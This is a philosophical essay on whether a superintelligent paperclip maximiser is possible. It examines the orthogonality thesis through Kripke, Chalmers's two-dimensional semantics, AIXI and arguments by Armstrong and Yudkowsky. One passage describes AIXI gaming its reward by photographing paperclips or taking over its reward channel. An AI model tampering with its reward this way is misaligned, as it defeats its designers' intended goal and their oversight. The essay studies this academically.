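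In one case, Wright imagines learning tomorrow that he came from another planet, like Superman, and that the couple he takes to be his biological parents adopted him. If people could not have had different biological parents, as Kripke holds, this scenario is impossible. Kripke would usually explain why it seems possible by saying that Wright is really imagining someone else who shares his surface features. Wright replies that he imagines having certain experiences without identifying himself by his features, so there is no lookalike to confuse with himself.

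In the other case, a mathematician doubts Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and imagines finding a counterexample. He can't imagine the actual numbers, since no such numbers exist, but he knows exactly what a counterexample would be and would recognise one if he saw it.

Bob Hale, Wright's long-time collaborator, described both cases more cautiously. He said that the mathematician imagines people *believing* that someone has found a counterexample, and that Wright imagines having misleading evidence about his birth. Wright objects that this approach doesn't work for pain, because when we imagine being in pain, we imagine the pain itself, and it makes little sense to talk of having misleading evidence that we are in pain.

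Neither philosopher discusses machines, but Hale's diagnosis fits the paperclip maximiser better than it fits pain. Most people imagine the maximiser from the outside, by picturing what it builds, what it says about its aims and perhaps what its engineers report. All of this is evidence about what it wants, and it could mislead. A defender of a linking claim can therefore say that superintelligence cannot be combined with the goal of maximising paperclips, and that people who think they have imagined the combination have only imagined evidence of it.

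Wright draws a more radical conclusion, that people can lucidly conceive of things that are impossible. He thinks this can happen because a concept rules something out for reasons too subtle for ordinary understanding to reveal, as with Fermat's theorem, or because a concept misrepresents the nature of the thing or leaves it out. Our ordinary concept of water leaves out its chemistry, which is why we can clearly imagine water without hydrogen.

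Someone who believes in an a posteriori link should similarly say that the concept of intelligence doesn't specify the mechanism behind it, which is why we can imagine intelligence with any goal. Like the appeal to functional duplicates, this explanation works only if intelligence has a hidden nature. If intelligence is just a skill, a hidden link would have to come from a subtle conceptual contradiction or from the nature of goals.

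Wright also mentions a policy of treating everything as possible until there are grounds to think it impossible. By that rule, the paperclip maximiser currently counts as possible. But water without hydrogen would also have counted as possible in 1750, only because nobody had yet done the chemistry.

### The brilliant creationist

An opponent of the thesis may object that we can just as easily imagine a creationist who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, yet nobody concludes from this that a superintelligence might well be a creationist. We expect it to work out the truth. If there are truths about what is worth pursuing, perhaps it would work those out too and lose interest in paperclips.

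This fails as an argument against the *possibility* of a paperclip maximiser, because a few brilliant creationists exist. The example shows that a trait can be imaginable and possible but still very unlikely in a very able mind. That is a useful warning to anyone who expects a paperclip maximiser because they can imagine one, but the orthogonality thesis isn't a claim about likelihood.

The opponent can make the case harder by supposing that the creationist has all the evidence we have and weighs it flawlessly. Such a person does seem impossible. A common reply distinguishes procedural rationality, which consists in following processes that can be described neutrally, such as considering competing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which consists in responding correctly to the reasons there are. The well-informed creationist is procedurally irrational. But Parfit's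 man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be procedurally rational, and Parfit argues that his preference is still irrational. A paperclip maximiser might likewise be procedurally perfect and care about the wrong thing.

This reply seems right about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is close to procedural rationality. An opponent can insist that good reasoning not only makes beliefs coherent but also lets us grasp new truths about value, as it lets us grasp truths of mathematics. But the opponent has to argue for this, not just assume it's part of what "intelligent" means, and it still doesn't follow that a machine that grasped such truths would act on them.

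Yudkowsky takes seriously the worry that arguments for orthogonality prove too much, since similar arguments might show that some superintelligences believe that 2 + 2 = 5. One of his arguments starts from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 descriptions, so the claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He concedes that this would not impress a sceptic, who could say the same about minds that get their sums wrong. The sceptic has a point, because a large number of cases does not guarantee an exception. There are infinitely many right-angled triangles, and all of them satisfy Pythagoras's theorem.

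Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails for designs. Nobody has described a simple and otherwise effective agent that lets its designer choose what it thinks 2 + 2 equals, but there are designs that let the designer choose the agent's goal.

### AIXI

The best-known design is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each cycle, AIXI performs an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. It aims to maximise its total reward by the last cycle, *m*. Because its environment is unknown, it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives each program *q* a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

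The combined weight of a whole history of observations and rewards, given the actions, is

w = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. In cycle *k*, AIXI then chooses its action by the rule

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

The letters in brackets after each "max" or Σ show what it ranges over, and "argmax" means the action that gives the highest value. It is easiest to read the rule from right to left:

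1. Take a possible future and multiply the total reward it contains by its weight.
2. At the last cycle, add these products up over everything AIXI might observe and receive, and pick the action with the highest sum.
3. Work back to the present in the same way, assuming that AIXI will also choose the best action at each later cycle, much as a chess program looks ahead.

Armstrong argues that such an agent can be given any measurable goal by pairing the goal with a reward signal. The agent gets rewards for bringing about the states the goal favours and none otherwise. For paperclips, one would connect a paperclip counter to the reward channel. The methods of prediction and planning stay the same whatever the reward is for. Armstrong describes AIXI as more successful, up to a finite constant, than any other agent that maximises a reward signal, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis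 seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

His other example is a computer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a good understanding of physics. It tells an obedient agent inside the universe what to do to achieve the agent's goal. AIXI is more informative because it replaces "understands everything" with a rule. This supplies some of the structural detail that van Inwagen asks for and that imagined paperclip factories lack.

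### What AIXI leaves out

No computer could run AIXI, because calculating the weights requires determining which programs eventually produce a given output, and no algorithm can do this for every program. AIXI is therefore impossible under our laws of nature if they allow only ordinary computation, but this doesn't show that it is metaphysically impossible. A world with different laws might contain a machine that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, though people who distrust such infinite sequences because of the Grim Reaper paradox may doubt that such a world is possible.

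There are computable versions, such as AIXI-tl, but even AIXI-tl is infeasible in practice. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Even if *l* is only 1,000 bits, enough to store 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

A deeper difficulty is that AIXI arguably always has the same final goal, reward, whichever counter it is connected to. Suppose that its rewards come from a camera that counts paperclips. If AIXI could get more reward by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera, or by taking control of the reward channel, it would do that, so paperclips are at best a means to reward. Connecting a stamp counter instead would change AIXI's surroundings but not its rule for choosing actions.

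The designer can repair this by replacing the sum of rewards in the rule with another function of everything the agent observes. The designer is free to choose the function, so one version might aim to see as much blue as possible and another to receive long strings of sevens. But, as Yudkowsky concedes, all such goals are about the agent's own inputs. To make an agent that cares about paperclips themselves, the designer would need a way to find the paperclips in every program that might describe the world. This is hard because two programs can predict the same observations while representing the world quite differently, and programs have no standard place for listing paperclips.

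AIXI only has goals about sense data, and how much this matters depends on which claim linking intelligence to final goals is at stake. If the claim is that every superintelligence has a moral goal, an agent that only wants to see blue is as good a counterexample as one that wants paperclips. But AIXI is not a counterexample to Christiano's suggestion that perhaps only goals about sense data could survive reflection in a powerful system.

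### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong knows that AIXI can't exist in practice, so he tries to extend the argument to machines that could. He imagines that an agent like AIXI has some goal G and has to design a machine that could exist in our world and pursue G. If the ideal agent can succeed, the real machine can exist, even though its designer could not. This is true, but most of what needs proving is that the agent can succeed. If no real machine could combine great intelligence with G, even the best possible designer would fail.

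Armstrong thinks that view has extravagant consequences. Someone who denies the thesis, he says, must hold that there is a goal G for which all of these are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.
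4. A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.
5. Nor could any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong acknowledges that the later claims follow from the first and show how strong it is. But true claims of impossibility sound just as extravagant when someone lists their consequences. For example, no human society could make water without hydrogen in a million years, no alien society could make it, and no natural process could produce it. Someone with a good reason to accept the first claim need not be troubled by the others.

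He finds the fourth claim especially implausible, as it seems contrary to everything we know about human nature. The opponent has an easier answer here because she need not accept the claim. Linking claims concern *final* goals. A society might work tirelessly towards G because a powerful being has threatened to destroy it otherwise, the sort of motive Armstrong suggests for the society in the third claim. Its final goal would then be survival, and its success would only show that intelligent agents can pursue G as a means.

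Actual cases also show what is possible, without relying on imagination or ideal agents. Armstrong points out that humans include saints, serial killers, self-cannibals and "instinctive accountants", and he argues that if people can build human-level machines at all, they could build one with any goal that some human has had. A few of these may be poor examples of final goals, since people sometimes have compulsions they would rather not have. Still, the variety of human goals is strong evidence against a tight link at human levels of intelligence, though much weaker evidence about levels that no human has reached.

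### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky has an argument that doesn't require an ideal agent. If aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would need to ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and how to find a plan that would produce many. These are factual questions, and they are no harder for someone who wants the paperclips themselves than for someone who wants the money. So if a superintelligence could make paperclips brilliantly for pay, an agent that wanted them for their own sake could do it just as well.

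The weak form of the conclusion is that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form is that the agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, because an agent is as tractable as its goal. Making paperclips is a tractable goal, but some goals are hopeless for any agent. For example, we couldn't control a cryptographic code computed from the quantum state of the universe, however much aliens paid us to do it.

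This is the most persuasive argument for the thesis, because it starts from the familiar fact that people regularly do excellent work towards ends that mean nothing to them. But these people also have other goals, which might help them think. Someone who makes paperclips for money is still curious, enjoys company and fears death. An opponent can say that a mind without any such final goals would not think as well.

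Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maximiser can do science without being curious, so long as it sees that science will lead to more paperclips. If we can see that more curiosity would help it, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser can see that too, and act accordingly. This reply works for an agent already intelligent enough to notice what it is missing, but it doesn't show that a mind could have that much intelligence without goals like curiosity in the first place.

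Yudkowsky accepts that it would count against his thesis if agents had special trouble keeping a goal such as paperclips while redesigning themselves. As evidence that they would not, he cites research on agents that reason about their own successors and preserve their goals. As of early 2017, the latest of these designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered, or something like 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size *n*. These designs were far from practical, but each left the choice of goal open. An opponent would have to claim that people could make such designs efficient only for certain goals, and Yudkowsky sees no sign of that.

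Christiano, commenting on the article, thought Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence far too high if the thesis is about efficiency. He asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a stupid search procedure with immense computing power. Yudkowsky suggested testing the thesis by whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had been thinking of efficiency that approaches 100 per cent as the agents become more sophisticated. Even for a threshold of 50 per cent, he would have called the thesis only "very likely". Such an inefficiency might matter a great deal in a competition between machines, but it would not support a linking claim, since an agent that thought 5 per cent less efficiently because it wanted paperclips would still be superintelligent.

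Christiano's question about stupid search also applies to AIXI, which achieves its results by considering every possible program. Armstrong would count AIXI as intelligent, since he cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in varied situations, not how. If "intelligence" refers to a particular mechanism instead, AIXI may only be a functional duplicate of an intelligent agent. There is a similar doubt about its goals. A designer can write a function into the agent's rule of choice, and the agent will steer towards whatever scores highly, but saying that it wants those things for their own sake requires a view about what final goals are.

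Suppose someone specified a machine completely, showed that our laws of nature allow it, and proved that it would outplan every human and turn whatever it could reach into paperclips. No later discovery could show that this machine was impossible. At most, we could discover that it wasn't really intelligent or that paperclips weren't really its final goal.

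## What two-dimensional semantics says about the paperclip maximiser

Two-dimensional semantics lets philosophers separate the question of whether a machine is possible from the question of whether it would count as intelligent. They evaluate each sentence at a possible world in two ways, depending on whether they suppose that world to be the actual one. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, David Chalmers uses this framework to argue that conceivability and possibility remain closely connected despite Kripke's examples. If he is right, a Kripkean link between intelligence and final goals might show that people have misdescribed the machine they imagine, but not that the machine is impossible.

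### Two ways to evaluate a sentence

Whether "water is H2O" is true in a world whose oceans hold XYZ, the liquid in Putnam's thought experiment, depends on how we consider that world. If we suppose that it is our own world, so that chemists have been wrong and our lakes contain XYZ, then water is XYZ and the sentence is false. If we instead accept that our lakes contain H2O and treat the XYZ world as a way things could have gone, then, if Kripke and Putnam are right, the liquid in its oceans isn't water, water is still H2O, and the sentence is true. In English, the verb form reflects this difference. If our lakes *contain* XYZ, water is not H2O, but if they *had contained* XYZ, they would not have contained water.

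Philosophers call these considering a world *as actual* and considering it *as counterfactual*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains how to put both in a grid. Each row supposes a different world to be actual, and each column is a world we are describing. For "water is H2O" the grid looks like this:

| | Describing the H2O world | Describing the XYZ world |
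|---|---|---|
| Supposing the H2O world is actual | True | True |
| Supposing the XYZ world is actual | False | False |

The *primary intension* of a sentence is its truth-value at each world when we suppose that world to be actual. We read it along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so here the sentence is true at the H2O world and false at the XYZ world. The *secondary intension* is the sentence's truth-value at each world when we treat that world as a way things might have been. We read it along the row for the actual world, which for us is the top row, where the sentence is true at every world.

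"Water is H2O" is necessary because its secondary intension is true at every world. It is also a posteriori, because its primary intension is false at some worlds and we need chemistry to find out whether ours is one of them.

A world considered as actual also needs a marked person and time, which philosophers call its centre, because a single universe could contain both Earth and Twin Earth. In that universe, "water" would refer to H2O for a speaker on Earth and to XYZ for a speaker on Twin Earth.

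### From conceivability to a possible world

People often cite "water is not H2O" as proof that something can be conceivable and yet impossible. Chalmers replies that when we conceive of this, we imagine something like the XYZ world, which is possible. We go wrong only if we know that our water is H2O and still describe that world as one where water is something else. The same is true of Kripke's other examples, such as heat.

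He generalises this into the principle that if a sentence is ideally conceivable, it is true at some possible world when we consider that world as actual. He calls a sentence that is true in this way *primarily possible*. The principle uses "conceivable" in a primary sense, which concerns what might turn out to be so, as far as reflection can tell. In the secondary sense, someone who knows that water is H2O can't conceive of water without hydrogen, but only of something that resembles water. The secondary sense depends on chemistry, so it gives no a priori route to conclusions about possibility.

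Goldbach's conjecture is not a counterexample to the principle, since there is no reason to think that both the conjecture and its denial would remain unrefuted after ideal reasoning. The principle has one version for negative conceivability and one for positive conceivability. The negative version is stronger, because it is easier for a sentence to be unrefuted than for someone to imagine, coherently and in detail, a situation that makes it true.

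Neither version implies that whatever is conceivable is possible in the ordinary sense. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible, but it is not true at any world considered as counterfactual. We can infer ordinary possibility from conceivability only if the sentence's primary and secondary intensions are the same.

### Semantically neutral terms

A term is *semantically neutral* if it applies to the same cases whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual. Chalmers (2004) treats "philosopher" as roughly neutral, because it picks out beings with certain characteristic attributes either way. "Water" is not neutral. We need to know whether the XYZ world is actual before we can say whether it contains water, but not to say whether its lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid.

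If every term in a sentence is neutral, its primary and secondary intensions coincide, so Chalmers's principle implies that if the sentence is ideally conceivable, what it describes is possible in the ordinary sense. Chalmers uses this in his argument about zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious people but have no experiences. "Conscious" seems neutral, because anything that feels like consciousness *is* consciousness, as Kripke observed about pain. So Chalmers argues that if zombies are ideally conceivable, they are possible, unless the physical terms in the description are not neutral.

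That exception matters to Chalmers because "mass" may refer to whatever property makes things resist acceleration and attract each other in our world. If another property did this in a different world, we might call it "schmass". Perhaps, then, when we think we are imagining a physical duplicate without consciousness, we are imagining a world of schmass, while real mass has a hidden nature that guarantees consciousness. Chalmers calls this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and concludes only that either it is true or materialism is false.

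"Paperclip" is presumably neutral, since a paperclip can be made of anything that will hold paper together, whereas "steel" is probably not. The contested terms in the description of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser are "intelligent" and "final goal".

### Two worlds and two readings of "intelligent"

Chalmers doesn't discuss the orthogonality thesis, but his framework applies to it directly. Let S be the sentence "some superintelligent agent has making paperclips as its only final goal", and assume for now that every term in it except "superintelligent" is neutral. Now consider two worlds:

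- In world 1, a mechanism M underlies all the sampled cases of intelligence, the ones speakers would point to if someone asked what they meant by the word. M is such that nothing running on it could have making paperclips as its only final goal.
- In world 2, a different mechanism N underlies the sampled cases. It does the same job as M, so systems running on N predict and plan just as well. But N permits the paperclip goal, and world 2 contains a machine running on N that outplans every human and wants only paperclips.

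If "intelligent" is a natural kind term, like "water", it refers to whatever mechanism our examples of intelligence share. If it is a role term, like "engine", it applies to anything that performs the relevant function. Superintelligence is a high degree of intelligence, so "superintelligent" is the same kind of term as "intelligent".

| | "Intelligent" as a natural kind term | "Intelligent" as a role term |
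|---|---|---|
| S at world 2, considered as actual | True: the sampled cases run on N, so "intelligent" refers to N, and the maximiser runs on N | True: the maximiser does the job |
| S at world 2, considered as counterfactual, with world 1 actual | False: "intelligent" refers to M, and the maximiser runs on N | True: the maximiser still does the job |
| Is S conceivable? | Yes, since reflection can't tell us that we don't live in world 2 | Yes, for the same reason |
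| Is S possible, with world 1 actual? | No | Yes |
| Is world 2 possible? | Yes | Yes |

Only the natural kind reading makes S conceivable yet impossible. On that reading, S is false at every world considered as counterfactual, including world 2, because everything intelligent runs on M and nothing running on M could have the goal. This requires the nature of M, and not just the laws of world 1, to rule out the goal.

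World 2 is possible on both readings, because changing what a word means doesn't change which worlds are possible. We can also describe its machine without the word "intelligent", as something that predicts and plans better than any human and pursues only paperclips for their own sake. That description is true of the machine whichever world is actual. On the natural kind reading, the machine is a functional duplicate of a superintelligent agent, so it would be just as dangerous to people whether or not we call it intelligent.

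If the link is of Kripke's kind, "no superintelligent agent has making paperclips as its only final goal" would be necessary and a posteriori, like "water is H2O". World 2 would be related to that sentence as the XYZ world is related to "water is H2O".

World 2 is possible in this example only by stipulation. To argue for its possibility from Chalmers's principle, someone would have to show that the neutral description of the machine is ideally conceivable, and nobody has ruled out a contradiction in that description too subtle for us to notice. World 1 is also actual only by stipulation. If our samples of intelligence turned out to run on something like N, S would be possible even on the natural kind reading.

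Chalmers's exception for Russellian monism has a counterpart here. A neutral description of the maximiser specifies what its parts do, but perhaps not the hidden nature of the matter they are made of. This makes no difference if predicting, planning and pursuing a goal are matters of structure, as playing chess is. A program plays the same chess on any hardware that runs it correctly. A defender of a link could use the exception only by arguing that having a final goal, or being intelligent, depends on the hidden nature of matter, as Russellian monists think consciousness does.

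### A necessity that would exclude world 2

To rule out the machine itself, and not just the application of a word to it, the link would have to be a different kind of necessity. Chalmers calls an a posteriori necessity *strong* if it is true at every possible world, even when we consider that world as actual. "Water is H2O" is not strong, because it is false at the XYZ world considered as actual.

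His example of what a strong necessity would be like comes from theology. Some people believe that an omniscient being exists necessarily, but that nobody could establish this by reflection. "Omniscient being" seems neutral, so they can't say the godless world we imagine is possible but misdescribed. They have to say there is no such world, even though an ideal reasoner would find nothing wrong with the idea of one.

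The corresponding claim about machines would be that, necessarily, nothing that predicts and plans better than any human pursues only paperclips for their own sake. This claim doesn't use the word "intelligent", so it doesn't depend on what that word means. If the claim were true and reflection could not establish it, it would be a strong necessity, and there would be no world 2.

Chalmers thinks there are no strong necessities. Kripke's examples can't support them by analogy, because each comes with a nearby possible world that explains why its denial is conceivable. A strong necessity would also be brute, since nothing would explain why some coherent situation could never have occurred.

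His deeper argument concerns why we need possible worlds. Even if only worlds with our laws of nature were possible, a physicist trying to discover those laws would still have to consider what would follow if they were different. To make sense of her reasoning, we need a space of worlds that includes every coherent alternative. With that space and the two ways of evaluating sentences, we can also account for Kripke's examples, so we don't need a second, narrower space of "metaphysically possible" worlds. Chalmers calls his position modal monism and his opponents' position modal dualism. He adds that if possibility were independent of conceivability, there might be just one possible world, "or 37", and it would be unclear why conceiving should be any guide to possibility.

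This bears on the stalemate that S5 creates between someone who finds the paperclip maximiser conceivable and someone who finds it conceivable that a necessary link rules it out. Yablo raises the same problem for Chalmers's principle with a god who exists necessarily, since it seems conceivable both that such a god exists and that it doesn't. Chalmers answers that only its non-existence is really conceivable. Conceiving of a necessary god would mean conceiving of a god who exists in every possible world even though a godless world is conceivable, and that amounts to conceiving that the principle is false.

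He could say the same about a brute link between planning and goals. Conceiving of a machine that wants paperclips is different from conceiving that no possible world contains one. This resolves the stalemate in favour of the machine being possible, but only for someone who already accepts the principle. Chalmers counts Yablo's argument among the most serious challenges to his view, along with mathematical statements that may be true but unprovable, such as the Continuum Hypothesis.

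As Chalmers points out, the usual necessitarian view of laws of nature gives only an ordinary a posteriori necessity, because a world with different laws, containing schmass instead of mass, is still possible. To get a strong necessity, one has to add that no possible world contains any fundamental properties or laws except ours, and Chalmers sees no good reason to accept this. In his view, a fundamental law that we can discover only through experience is a law of nature and therefore contingent. On that view, a brute link between planning and goals could be nomologically necessary at most.

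### The defence of strong necessities

Many physicalists accept strong necessities to resist the zombie argument. They think experiences are physical states, that only science could show this, and that zombies are therefore conceivable but impossible. Goff and Papineau, in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, make the general case for allowing such necessities, although they disagree about why Chalmers is wrong and write separate halves of the paper.

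Goff and Papineau begin with the names "Cicero" and "Tully", which refer to the same Roman. With "water", we can use the idea of a clear liquid in lakes to describe a possible world that makes "water is not H2O" seem true. But some terms may be *radically opaque*, meaning they refer to a thing without revealing anything substantive about it. If "Cicero" and "Tully" are like this, we have no such idea to use in describing a world that makes "Cicero is not Tully" seem true. Chalmers replies that there are worlds where the two names trace back to different men, and that if we discovered ours was one of them, we would conclude that Cicero was not Tully. Goff and Papineau think this debate about examples can't be settled, because it is unclear what principles determine which extra content a term has.

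Philip Goff defines possibility in terms of a stricter kind of conceivability. A *transparent* concept reveals what it is to have the property it refers to. "Million-sided object" is transparent, because anyone who understands it knows what it takes to have a million sides, but "water" is not. For Goff, a situation is possible if it remains conceivable when we know what we are conceiving of. This allows strong necessities, but only where the concepts are not transparent. The concept of skill at prediction and planning seems transparent, so Goff's view gives little help to someone who wants to exclude world 2, unless the concept of a final goal is not transparent.

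David Papineau denies that possibility has anything to do with conceivability, and suggests that it reflects the ways history could have gone differently, causally speaking. He uses the example of his father, Owen, and his birthplace, Como. A different father is as easy to conceive as a different birthplace, yet if people have their parents essentially, only the different birthplace is possible. Learning the facts doesn't distinguish the two cases, because "his father is Owen and is not Owen" and "his birthplace is Como and is not Como" are equally contradictory. So conceivability can't explain why parents are essential and birthplaces are not.

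That is a good objection to deriving essences from conceivability, and it fits Salmon's point that essences don't follow from a theory of reference either. But it doesn't give an example of a strong necessity. Papineau could not have had a different father, but there is a possible world where a man just like him, with the same name, has a different father. If we discovered that we live in that world, we would say that Papineau's father was not Owen. Someone who accepts Papineau's approach to possibility still needs a reason to think that the causal alternatives exclude world 2. Nothing in that approach obviously excludes a planner built on a different mechanism, so the reason would have to come from elsewhere.

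### Whether the appeal to special concepts carries over

The most popular defence of strong necessities applies only to experience. Its supporters claim that we think about our experiences with special *phenomenal concepts*, and that the peculiarities of these concepts explain why zombies are conceivable even though they are impossible.

Brian Loar's version, as Chalmers reports it, compares phenomenal concepts to recognitional concepts. Someone who has seen a few cacti may form the concept "that sort of cactus", which refers to the same plants as a botanist's concept, although no amount of reflection would reveal this. Loar adds that phenomenal concepts refer to experiences directly, without going through some contingent effect. The concept of pain could then refer to a brain state, and no possible world, even considered as actual, would separate the two. Chalmers objects that the two cactus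 concepts can refer to the same plants because one of them picks the plants out by how they look, which is contingent. Loar's account of phenomenal concepts removes this contingent element, and without it we no longer have a reason to expect concepts as different as those of pain and a brain state to refer to the same thing.

Katalin Balog, in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, tries to show that the argument about zombies undermines itself. Her target is a version due to Chalmers and Frank Jackson, on which physicalism requires every truth to follow a priori from a complete physical description of the world. Truths about pain do not seem to follow, so physicalism is false. Balog's reply has four steps:

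1. Suppose the argument is sound, so that a zombie world is possible. It contains a zombie twin of Jackson, who gives the same lectures in the same words.
2. The twin's word "pain" plausibly refers to a brain state, the one that reliably goes with his use of the word. So what he says about being in "pain" is often true.
3. The twin can't deduce such truths from physics either, because his concept has the same place in his reasoning as Jackson's has in Jackson's.
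4. So if Jackson's premises are true, the twin's are true too. But the twin's conclusion is false, because his world is purely physical. One of the premises must therefore be false, and Balog thinks it is the requirement of a priori deduction.

Chalmers denies the second step. When the zombie says "someone is phenomenally conscious", it says something false, so the zombie's argument has a false premise where Jackson's has a true one. Balog also offers a version without zombies, in which yogis can directly detect certain states of their brains, without thinking of them as brain states and without any accompanying feeling. The yogis are in the states they report, so Chalmers's reply about zombies doesn't apply to them. Chalmers might say instead that the yogis' concept refers to whatever state sets off their recognition, and that in other worlds this could be a different state.

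In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers presents a dilemma for every version of the phenomenal concept strategy. As *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* summarises it, the appeal to phenomenal concepts either opens a new explanatory gap that physicalists can't close or fails to do what they want. Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara replies that zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so Chalmers can't use them as he does in the dilemma.

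Even if physicalists win, their strategy is of little use to someone who thinks intelligence and goals are necessarily linked. The concept of pain is supposed to be special because a person applies it directly, on the basis of being in pain, whereas we judge intelligence, at least in Bostrom's sense, by what a system can do. Papineau notes that Chalmers repeatedly argues that learning and memory are comparatively easy to explain, because our concepts of them specify roles and we can look for the physical processes that play those roles. Prediction and planning seem to be like learning and memory in this respect, not like pain.

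"Final goal" is less clear. We often know what we want without watching our own behaviour, and some wants have a feeling to them, so someone might argue that "wanting" is a recognitional concept for a state we find in ourselves. But even then, a machine without that state could pursue paperclips with perfect persistence. We would have learned that it doesn't *want* paperclips, but world 2 would still be possible under a different description.

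Loar and Balog try to explain how one thing can seem like two because we have two concepts of it, whereas a linking claim connects two things that really are different, a skill and a goal. Chalmers makes a similar point about a necessary god, which would still be something over and above the physical even if physical facts necessitated its existence. The philosophers who defend strong necessities about experience want to show that nothing is over and above the physical, so their explanations give no model for a brute connection between separate things.

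A defender of the link might borrow a simpler idea from Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, who say that zombies are conceivable because we use independent mental faculties to think about physical processes and experiences. Perhaps we also assess ability and motive separately, which is why we can imagine any level of ability combined with any motive. But as Chalmers replies, we also think about colour and shape in separate ways, and nobody infers that red squares are impossible. Explaining psychologically why we can conceive of something does not show that it is impossible.

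### Objections to the framework

Some philosophers reject two-dimensional semantics itself, or the use that Chalmers makes of it. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, as Chalmers reports them, doubt that even "water boils at 100 degrees" follows a priori from a complete microphysical description of the world. Jackson thinks that such truths do follow. Balog sets out his reasoning for a sentence about how much of the Earth's surface water covers, and in outline it goes:

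1. Water is the clear, odourless liquid that fills the oceans. (A priori, according to Jackson.)
2. H2O is the clear, odourless liquid that fills the oceans, and it covers most of the Earth's surface. (From the physical description.)
3. So water is H2O, and water covers most of the Earth's surface.

If the first step is not a priori, the deduction fails. We might then be unable to rule out by reflection that water boils at a different temperature even though all the microphysical facts are the same. Since that scenario is impossible, it would be a counterexample to the negative version of Chalmers's principle. Chalmers defends the deductions, and adds that the positive version avoids this counterexample in any case, because nobody can coherently imagine a world with exactly our microphysics where water behaves differently.

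For the paperclip maximiser, this objection mainly affects the natural kind reading. To say that S is true at world 2 considered as actual, we have to judge that "intelligent" would refer to N if world 2 were ours, and reflection alone may not settle that. Chalmers's fallback is to ask what we would conclude if we accepted that our world was like world 2 and thought it over, whether or not the conclusion was strictly a priori. On the role reading there is less to dispute, because world 2 is already described as containing a machine that does the job.

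Allen and Cumpa raise a different objection in *The Necessity of Conceivability*. They argue that conceivability can be a guide to possibility only if whatever is conceivable is necessarily conceivable. But conceiving is a psychological process, and Chalmers holds that causal processes could have worked differently. If he makes an exception for conceiving, it is ad hoc, and if he accepts necessary causal powers in general, his zombie argument fails. Chalmers could answer that ideal conceivability depends on what good reasoning could rule out and not on anyone's psychology, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on the laws that govern the brains of the people who check it.

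Soames wrote a book against two-dimensionalism, *Reference and Description*. In *Scott Soames' Two-Dimensionalism*, Chalmers (2006) says that Soames traces the approach partly to "slips, errors, or misleading suggestions" by Kripke and the philosopher David Kaplan. Chalmers replies that the book is mostly about whether primary intensions capture what people say and believe. His own argument needs only a definite answer to whether a sentence is true at a world considered as actual, so it doesn't require primary intensions to capture what people say and believe.

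Soames's own account of a posteriori necessity doesn't let a defender of a hidden link exclude the paperclip maximiser in world 2. The defender could put world 2 in the same category as the world where Kripke is a robot, which Soames takes to be conceivable but never possible. But Soames excludes the robot world by appeal to Kripke's essence, which still allows a world with a robot that looks and talks like him. The defender would have to show that a lookalike is impossible too, and an essential property of intelligence can't show that.

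Stalnaker also uses the two-dimensional grid, but for a more modest purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses it to describe what people communicate when they are partly ignorant or mistaken about what their own words mean. He doesn't assume that speakers can work out a priori what their words would refer to in every possible situation. Someone who follows him can accept that S has different truth values at world 2 on the two readings of "intelligent" without accepting Chalmers's principle. But they would treat the choice between the readings as a question about how people use the word, and reflection on the concept might not be enough to answer it.

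## Whether "intelligence" names a hidden nature or a role

People who write about advanced machines usually define intelligence by what a system can achieve, so in their usage the word names a role. Some philosophers think that whether the ordinary word applies also depends on how the system achieves it. If they are right, scientists might discover that all intelligent agents must share certain inner workings, which could include a link to certain final goals.

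### Definitions by what a system can do

Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill because he wants to work out what different systems would do, and for that purpose it matters how well a system plans, not whether it meets some richer standard of rationality. Armstrong also counts any method that works as intelligence.

The most precise definition of this type is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compare definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and distil from them the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then express this mathematically:

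Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each action it might take next.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
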